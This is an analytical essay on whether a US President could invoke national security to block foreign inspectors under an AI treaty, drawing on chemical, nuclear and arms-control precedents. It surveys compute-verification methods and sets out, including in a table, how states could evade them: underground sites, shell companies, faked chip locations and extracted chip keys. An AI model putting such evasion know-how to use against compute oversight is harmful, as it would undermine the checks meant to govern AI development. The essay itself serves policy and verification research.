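If Washington wanted to turn inspectors away, it could cite the accord, say that independent auditors already examine the labs, and offer their findings in place of a visit. Nuclear inspection is a partial precedent, because the IAEA relies to some extent on the work of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. But the IAEA still sends its own inspectors to European plants. Euratom's inspectors also work for a public body with legal powers, whereas an AI company could replace an auditor it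 disliked.

The accord also makes one kind of security claim harder to defend. Once a lab has let an outside firm study its controls, the government can't plausibly say that no outsider may see them. It would have to explain why a foreign inspector bound by secrecy rules is more dangerous than an American auditor bound by a contract. It could reasonably answer that the inspector might pass what he learned to a hostile government, but that concern is about who is chosen as inspector, so it would justify careful vetting more easily than refusing all foreign inspectors.

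The administration has also taken limited steps with China. After Trump's summit with Xi in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not say which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

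By October 2, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The November meeting in Shenzhen produced no published agreement on inspections. In the Paris declaration of November 9, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, but they did not agree to admit foreign officials (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

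A hotline carries only what each side chooses to report. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, but it took them until 1987 to sign a treaty that let each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The AI channel could lead to similar inspections, but it does not yet require either country to let anyone verify what it reports.

### How tightly negotiators could draw the exception

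If a later President did want an inspection agreement, American law would very probably contain a security exception, whatever the negotiators wrote. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. An inspection treaty would need such a law anyway, to deal with warrants and penalties. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and a year later Congress gave the President the power to refuse inspections. Congress would likely add at least as much protection to a law on AI inspections.

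Foreign negotiators can't change an American statute, but they can decide whether a treaty permits the United States to refuse an inspection. Refusing on national security grounds would break the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the US Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards gives the United States a right to refuse that other governments accepted in advance.

Drafters have many options between those two models. They could replace "national security" with a list of protected items, such as nuclear design data, and leave everything else open to inspection. They could require a government that refuses a visit to answer the inspectors' question some other way within a fixed number of days. They could also cap how many visits a state may refuse each year, much as New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's inspections at 18 a year.

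Penalizing a country for refusing inspection might work better than arguing about its reasons. If one country closed a site to inspectors, the treaty could let the others close an equal number, or could cut the country off from shared benefits such as safety research or access to chips. Governments would then not have to prove bad faith, which is nearly impossible when the evidence is secret. The penalty might deter a President who was using national security as a pretext, but it would not deter one protecting a real secret.

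The alternative is to let an outside body judge the claim, as the 2019 WTO panel did in a limited way in Ukraine's case against Russia. The United States rejects outside review of such claims in trade disputes, and its negotiators would surely ask for the wording they proposed at the 2025 plastics talks, which would leave a judge almost nothing to examine.

The United States would be in a strong position to negotiate a national security exemption, because an AI agreement without the American labs would cover too little of the frontier to be worth much. But the exemption would apply to every other party too.

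### What a defense contract would add

The wording of the exception also determines whether defense contracts matter. Under a clause like section 6727, the chemical statute, they would add nothing to the President's legal power. The President could exempt even a lab that made only homework software if he or she saw a possible threat to national security in an inspection.

Under other wordings, a connection to the government could decide the matter:

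| Wording of the exception | What Washington would have to claim | What a defense contract or state program would add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that "may pose a threat" to national security, as in section 6727 | The President sees a possible threat | No legal power, but a better explanation |
| Activities of "direct national security significance" and places associated with them, as in the nuclear protocol | The site has a link to such an activity | Possibly the whole case |
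| Systems used exclusively for military or security purposes, as in the EU's AI Act | The system has no civilian use | Enough for a separate military model, too little for one that the public also uses |
| Measures connected to a real emergency, as the 2019 WTO panel read the trade clause | A war or comparable crisis exists | Very little |
| Managed access only, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Nothing, because no right of refusal exists | A reason to cover particular equipment |

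A good explanation for a refusal has some value even where the law doesn't require one. Other governments would have to decide whether to treat an American refusal as a breach, and Congress would have to decide whether to support it. Both would more readily accept a refusal for a data center that serves the Pentagon's classified networks than for one that trains a popular chatbot. Judges might be even easier to persuade, since the D.C. Circuit accepted the Secretary's view of Anthropic without demanding much evidence.

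Under a clause modeled on the nuclear protocol, a lab's defense contracts could be used to justify exempting its data centers from inspection. A company might train a commercial model at a data center in Texas and later sell a copy to the Pentagon. Officials could argue that military planning with the model is an activity of direct national security significance and that the data center is a location "associated" with it. Opponents would answer that the military activity takes place on the Pentagon's own network, months after the training run ended, and that the word "direct" must exclude something. By the officials' reasoning, a factory that sells trucks to both the Army and the public would also be closed to inspectors. The opponents' reading is better, but under the American interpretation of the nuclear clause, only the US government could choose between the two.

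A training run would be much easier to exempt if an agency trained its own model on a government supercomputer. The government would own the machine and direct the work, and it could point to a military purpose from the start. This would be the strongest case for an exemption, but no public document describes such a run for a large general-purpose model.

The administration has also weakened its own case for treating the private labs as a national security matter. In 2026 the White House said that overseeing AI models would be government overreach, and Trump told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Foreign diplomats would cite both remarks if American officials described the same companies' training runs as part of national defense.

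A contract-based exemption would also have odd results. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, while the Pentagon has been allowed to shut Anthropic out of military work. Inspectors could then visit Anthropic, the one lab the Secretary of Defense had labeled a security risk, but not its three competitors. A lab could also gain the exemption by selling the government a token service, such as the $1 access to Claude that Anthropic once offered federal agencies. Drafters could close that loophole by exempting only buildings used solely for government work.

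### If China claimed the same exemption

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on September 23, 2026, that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and invited governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China promoted. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), mentions no inspections.

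In July, China called for equal AI sovereignty in a paper it submitted to a UN meeting on cyberspace, according to Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that after the September summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would pursue talks with Washington but still regarded the UN as the main channel. Beijing thus sounds much friendlier to international governance than Washington does, but it also declined to join the European leaders' appeal, and its insistence on sovereignty gives it a reason to refuse foreign inspectors.

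If the treaty let the United States decide what was too sensitive to inspect, China would get the same right and might benefit more from it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work, and state investors hold small stakes with board seats in units of some of the country's largest technology companies. If government ties were enough to exempt a lab, almost any Chinese lab could qualify. Such a clause would give the most protection to the companies under the most state control, so American negotiators would be foolish to propose it.

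The nuclear bargain avoided this problem because its members had already accepted unequal duties. China, as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, also got lenient terms. Its additional protocol, in force since 2002, mostly covers nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China expected the IAEA to find out what the other's weapons laboratories were doing, whereas learning what the other country's AI labs were doing would be the main purpose of an AI agreement.

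Russia used an exemption in the New START treaty to close its sites to American inspectors. The treaty let either side exempt a site from inspection temporarily, in exceptional cases. In August 2022 Russia exempted all its sites at once, complaining that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from traveling to the United States. Washington declared Russia in violation the following January. Russia suspended its participation in February, and by June the United States had revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The war in Ukraine had ruined relations by then, so the exemption was hardly the only cause, but it let Moscow stop inspections while saying that it was still following the treaty.

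If both countries exempted frontier AI from inspection, the United States would probably be hurt more. Chinese analysts can read American companies' announcements, financial filings and lawsuits, and American employees talk to reporters. Washington has fewer such sources on Chinese data centers. Kuiken, who proposed the congressional commission's AGI program, warned that the United States could not count on its intelligence agencies to see a Chinese breakthrough coming. If that is true, the United States has a strong reason to accept inspectors at its own data centers in exchange for inspectors in China.

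The opposite view rests on America's lead, which is mainly an argument for staying out of an agreement altogether. A country that is ahead has more secrets to lose, and it may learn little from visiting a rival's less advanced labs. A President who expected to reach superintelligence first, and to gain a decisive advantage from it, might think any inspection a bad trade, but would also have little reason to sign an agreement that limited the largest training runs.

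Once the country had joined, the President's choice would depend on how much there was to hide and for how long. Closing one site to inspectors for a few months, with an explanation, would annoy other governments but might not end the agreement. The IAEA has accepted American exclusions for decades, though everybody expected those. Closing every frontier lab would leave nothing to inspect in the country that most needed inspecting, and China would have no reason to keep its own labs open. A President could do this only once, because the United States would then be unable to inspect Chinese labs and would have an agreement in name only, which is worse for most purposes than having refused to sign.

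It is therefore plausible that a President would use the national security exception for a particular site, but doubtful that one who wanted the agreement to last would use it for the whole industry. No President is known to have refused a chemical inspection, but this is only limited reassurance about AI, because inspections of places like paint factories have never threatened anything that Washington regarded as a decisive advantage.

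### Whether the government could answer for its labs

Some people conclude the opposite from the same contracts and programs. They argue that an agreement would be easier to reach if the government controlled the labs, because it could then make and keep promises about them. Aschenbrenner expressed a similar hope that a government project could lead to a bargain with other countries.

International law gives the idea some support. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do and for what private people do under its direction or control. It generally isn't responsible for what a private company does on its own initiative, unless the state had a duty to prevent it and failed. If an independent lab secretly exceeded a compute limit, Washington could say it hadn't known, but other governments would know to blame Washington if a federal program did so.

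Control would also save time. The United States submitted its chemical industry declaration three years late, partly because officials couldn't collect data from private companies until Congress passed a law and the Commerce Department wrote the rules. A government that ran the AI labs could collect the data itself. Chinese negotiators might also more readily believe an American promise, since they are used to a government that can tell companies what to do.

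But control helps a government that wants to cheat as much as one that wants to comply. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built up a vast secret germ weapons program and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a state organization that supposedly made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked there. A private company would have had shareholders, competitors and perhaps a worried board, any of whom might have exposed the program.

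Government control can also leave decisions about inspection to officials with a stake in the outcome. The Commerce Department escorts chemical inspectors around factories it doesn't own, so it loses little if they see something embarrassing. An agency that ran its own AI program would be judging requests to inspect itself. The result would probably resemble US nuclear policy, under which the United States offered the IAEA access to privately run power plants but not to the government's weapons complex.

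Those weapons sites stayed closed to the IAEA because the agency's members had never negotiated access to them. When the United States wanted to inspect a rival's weapons plant, it opened one of its own to inspection. Under a 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years. In return, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The plant belonged to Hercules, a private company and major defense contractor, and was inspected because of its national security work.

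## How much an exemption would hide, and what inspectors could still check

Soviet inspectors watched the gate of the Hercules plant in Magna while it went on making rocket motors. They learned what they had come to find out without ever entering the plant. A security exemption for AI could be similarly narrow, leaving inspectors able to learn what they need, or it could close a whole data center to them to protect a small part of it.

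### Defense sites that foreigners inspected

The 1987 missile treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at Magna and 30 at Votkinsk, day and night. The first Soviet team, a colonel and 21 inspectors, reached Magna on July 2, 1988. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the arrangement, they could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. A two-mile fence enclosed the 185-acre site. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through each week, and any that could hold the largest stage of a banned missile had to leave by a single road. The inspectors could stop, measure and weigh those vehicles, but not ones too small to carry a rocket motor.

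Votkinsk was a harder case because the Soviets were still assembling the SS-25 there, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. The missiles' second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters. Negotiators agreed that the Americans could scan departing railcars with an imaging machine that measured the missile without opening its canister. Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a canister and look inside.

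The Americans insisted on stationing inspectors at the plants, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. They had no factory equivalent to the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, so in return they offered Magna, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. If the Soviets had stopped assembling similar missiles for a year, both sides would have lost the right to monitor.

Soviet inspectors also went to five other American sites that month, including an Air Force base in Arizona and a General Dynamics plant in San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

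The START treaties of 1991 and 2010 let inspectors visit working nuclear bases. Under New START, the 2010 treaty, Russian officers could visit bases such as Minot in North Dakota. They chose a missile, and their hosts told them how many warheads it carried. The hosts then uncovered the front of the missile but left a shroud over the warheads, so the Russians could count the shapes underneath without seeing the design. If the Americans said that an object was not nuclear, the Russians could test it with a radiation detector that both governments had approved. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests these short, highly structured visits as a model for counting chips.

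The United States also had to destroy its chemical weapons under international supervision, as did Russia. OPCW inspectors worked at the Army's destruction plants until the last plant finished in July 2023. One plant was at the Pueblo depot in Colorado, which had also received Soviet missile inspectors in 1988. The OPCW inspectors had to check whether the Army had destroyed the munitions it had declared, and Washington wanted them to be able to confirm that it had. The weapons were old and their chemistry was well known, so an inspector could learn little of military value from watching their destruction.

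AI is a more sensitive subject for inspection because its secrets are current. A rocket motor also has to be moved by truck, while a trained model can leave a data center over a cable, so a guard at the gate would catch very little. But inspectors could still count chips, much as Russian inspectors counted warheads covered by a shroud.

### One data center under three clauses

Suppose an inspectorate asks to visit a data center in Texas where an American company has 100,000 chips. Of these, 5,000 do classified work for the Pentagon, and the other 95,000 train and run commercial models.

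Under a clause like the one in the American chemical statute, the President could refuse the whole visit, so inspectors would not see even the 95,000 chips with no secrets on them. They also could not confirm that only 5,000 chips did classified work, so a cautious foreign government would have to assume that any of the 100,000 might be used to break the agreement.

The American nuclear protocol excludes "associated" locations. If an AI treaty did the same, the share of chips hidden could depend as much on the company's floor plan as on the treaty's wording. In a building with ten halls of 10,000 chips each, officials might close only one hall if it held all the classified chips, leaving 90 percent of the chips open to inspectors. If the company had spread the classified work over four halls, closing all four would leave 60 percent open. Officials could also close the whole building, arguing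 that the halls share a power supply, a cooling system and a network.

With managed access alone, inspectors would enter every hall, though the host could cover the 5,000 classified machines. They could count all 100,000 chips and examine the records of 95,000 of them.

| Exception | Chips inspectors could count | Chips whose records they could examine | Most that the unexamined chips could compute in a year |
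|---|---|---|---|
| President refuses the visit | None | None | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
| "Associated" locations, one hall closed | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| "Associated" locations, whole building closed | None | None | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Managed access only | 100,000 | 95,000 | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

### What 5,000 chips could train

The figures in the last column of the table are based on an assumed speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip, about that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the assumed average is 40 percent of that speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 5,000 chips would perform 5,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million, or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations in a year.

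In about two months, the hidden chips could perform more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training above which the European Union places extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, the same figure the Biden administration used for its reporting rule, and the hidden chips would reach a little over half of that in a year. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is more than twice as fast, so 5,000 of those would cross that threshold within a year.

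The largest commercial training runs use far more computation than this. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues estimated that the most powerful models of the time were trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Newer models probably used more, but the labs rarely publish the figures. The 5,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to match Grok 4's training run, while all 100,000 chips could do it in about five months.

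A 5 percent exemption would hide a training run as large as the biggest of 2024, which might be tolerable in an agreement about the very largest models. Refusing to admit any inspectors would defeat such an agreement, because it would hide a run as large as those of 2025.

These figures cover only training. The same 5,000 chips could instead run copies of a finished model, for instance to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and a limit on training runs would not apply to that work.

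### Checks that need no entry

If the President turned the inspectors away from the Texas site, other governments would still have ways to study it. Wasil and colleagues examined ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs and data centers, and suggested for each one how a state might get around it. Inspectors or foreign governments could use most of them without entering the building:

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it |
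|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | The size of a data center, its cooling equipment and its heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Power use | Roughly how much computing a site does | Mask its consumption, or put it inside a power plant |
| Customs and sales records | How many advanced chips a country has imported | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
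| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What people inside are actually doing | Keep the team small and secretive |
| Tracking and reporting features on chips | Where a chip is, or a forbidden use of it | Alter the chip or its software, or fake its location |

Images and power readings would work well for the Texas site as a whole. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so 100,000 would draw about 120 megawatts. A load that size would be hard to hide, and no one is trying to hide this one. But a power meter outside the fence can't show whether 5,000 chips are doing intelligence analysis or a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even power readings taken inside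 the building could separate the two if a determined government disguised the work.

Chip records are more promising. Fewer than 20 factories in the world make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, since a country could hide a data center more easily than its total number of chips. If sales records showed that 100,000 chips had gone to a site in Texas, a foreign government could estimate the site's capacity without entering it. Tracking would have to start with an inventory, though, because millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of them.

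Devices on the chips could fill part of the gap. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. The chip signs each answer with a secret digital key. If a government's engineers extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a state with billions of dollars to spend.

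Another proposed method is a separate processor that checks on the AI chip, with both sealed in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Engineers might need one or two years to develop it and another year to make it and fit it to existing chips. Someone would have to enter the building to install it, so it would replace later visits but not the first.

Researchers disagree most about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect programs that protect and reward them to be effective. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think these programs can work in open settings such as academic research but not for militaries or secret government projects. A state can choose loyal people for the secret work, hide the violation from everyone else, and threaten the families of those who might talk. Harack and colleagues have the better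 argument about the 5,000 classified chips, where speaking to an inspectorate could also mean prison. Whistleblowing is more likely to work for the other 95,000, which belong to a company whose engineers change jobs, talk to reporters and sometimes sue.

### Checks that leave the secrets covered

Physical inspection remains the simplest method when the host allows entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, rates it as ready to use now, but visits take a lot of labor and don't show what happens between them. The survey also cites a scale of audits whose top level combines short-notice visits, tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. The researchers who devised the scale did not consider that level feasible yet.

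A host with 5,000 covered machines would need to show that they were not carrying out a large training run, without revealing what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart's best idea for this is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model answering questions sends out only a little text. The host could divide its classified chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would examine the cables and monitor them for changes, without needing to read any code.

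In the Texas example, this would turn the 5,000 chips into 39 small clusters. Working alone for a year, each could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well under the European threshold. The Pentagon could keep using its models. The method resembles the rule at Magna, where inspectors cared only whether a vehicle was big enough to hold a missile stage. The method would not suit an agency that wanted to train its own large classified model, but the agreement is meant to limit such training.

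Harack and colleagues designed a more ambitious system for hosts that want to keep training. As the chips work, equipment on the network produces cryptographic commitments, short strings calculated from the data that do not reveal it but let the host prove later that it has not replaced the data. The host then sends the encrypted records to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard together. Programs there check the records against the agreement's rules, and only the result leaves the center.

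In theory, inspectors would learn only that a classified run had obeyed the rules. But the Pentagon would have to send its secrets, in encrypted form, to a building it shared with China. Harack and colleagues say their designs depend on cutting-edge security. Their method also doesn't cover models that use the internet or other outside tools, as many now do.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, presents a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. It does not cover how to tell whether the recorded work was allowed or whether the host has more chips elsewhere. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets.

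Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI inside weapons to remain limited even then.

Militaries might also refuse to reveal where their chips are, because an enemy could then bomb the chips. Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data center in a shipping container, inspecting it, sealing it and letting the host move it to a secret place, from which it would keep sending data to the inspectors. An enemy might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors registered it. If a chip broke, the container would have to go back to the inspection site.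 Harack and colleagues rightly call the idea highly speculative.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of chips working for several months. The classified chips in Texas would qualify. Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule against frontier models specialized for military purposes, which a treaty could enforce by limiting the use of weapons data in training. They concede that their methods don't cover small models, which may often be good enough for a narrow military task.

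Six kinds of evidence could back one another up. Three come from hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hardware methods would probably be open to cheating until engineers had done much more work on them, and the other three depend on people whom a government can pressure or mislead.

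*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a newer study of ways to enforce AI agreements, considers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems. A technically feasible method could still be useless in a building the President has closed to inspectors.

Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart all recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, which is the cheapest recommendation in these studies to carry out. Foreign inspectors would learn very little from walking past a row of servers, but they might learn a great deal if they had to pass an experimental aircraft to get there. If the Texas company moved its 5,000 classified chips to a separate building, officials would have much less reason to close the other 95,000 to inspectors.

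### How draft treaties handle security sites

None of these methods settles how much a state may keep closed to inspectors, which is for negotiators to decide. Private groups have already drafted several AI treaties. One of the simplest, which Andrea Miotti worked on, is *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*. Its main provision bans developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. The ban would apply to military models as well as commercial ones.

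MIRI's draft is much more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances, keep today's safe AI applications available, track chips and check what their owners use them for. The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A room with 5,000 chips is over 300 times that size and could exceed the training limit in about six days. Even one of the 128-chip groups could exceed it within a year.

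The draft is so strict because its writers think superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) begins with the claim that if "anyone, anywhere" builds it with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Anyone who believes that has no reason to treat an army's data center less strictly than a company's. A government that mainly worries about terrorists or a sudden Chinese lead would see much less danger in its own classified work and would ask for an exemption.

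*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was written by people who say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. They offer it as an example and expect governments to spread its contents over several treaties. Military computing could then have its own agreement, with its own inspectors and probably far fewer members.

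Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise that MIRI would probably find too generous. A treaty could let each state exempt a fixed number of sites or computing jobs from inspection, then lower the limit over time. Other governments could still see how much of a country's computing was exempt. A state could also deposit a cryptographic commitment to the location and contents of each secret site and reveal them years later, when the information was less useful to an enemy. If the list turned out to be false, the other states would find out, but perhaps too late to respond.

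For the Texas site, an exemption limited to 5,000 chips would be far better for inspectors than a general national security clause, but the limit would have to be a national total. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers to become able to train one model across many distant data centers, such as 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. If every large data center could exempt 5,000 chips, a government with 20 of them could lawfully assemble a hidden cluster as big as the whole Texas site. Scher and Thiergart suppose that spreading the work out might cost 30 percent more, which a government could easily afford.

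### The skeptics' reply

The simplest objection is that a government doesn't need an exemption to cheat. Scher and Thiergart themselves think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, if it could get the chips. In 2024 the world had about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of power, and any of them could have held such a cluster. Harack and colleagues answer that the supply of chips is limited, so any chip that inspectors account for can't be hidden elsewhere. That argument holds as long as nobody is making chips in secret.

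A capped exemption is less dangerous than a hidden site in one respect, because everyone knows how many chips it covers. But that knowledge quickly becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, training an equally capable model might take about 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. The 5,000 hidden chips could do that much computation in under a year. The compute needed could fall even faster if AI systems speed up AI research.

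To keep the exemption from hiding more as algorithms improve, the treaty would have to shrink it. A limit of 5,000 chips would need to drop to about 1,700 after one year and 560 after two, and faster if the military also bought better chips. Military leaders would be unlikely to welcome these cuts. A treaty could instead try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such a ban could be checked, but researchers can develop new algorithms without a large data center.

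Baker and colleagues accept much of this. They don't think any agreement could prevent a particular level of AI ability forever. Verification could instead monitor the most advanced models, giving governments time to understand a new danger and prepare defenses before everyone can build models that pose it. By that standard, an exemption does a great deal of harm if it hides the leading labs, but limited harm if it hides work two years behind them.

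Daley is more pessimistic about whether governments would agree on the checks. *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a certain size. Each check that gives one side more confidence may expose something the other wants to protect. If inspectors hold back to avoid this, doubts remain, and opponents at home use them to demand more checks. Better AI makes both problems worse, because it can both find violations in a set of records and extract secrets from them.

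Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so doubtful cases needed inspections. Moscow offered three a year, Washington wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. The United States carried out several hundred more underground tests before it stopped in 1992. An AI treaty that covered commercial data centers but left out military ones would follow the same pattern.
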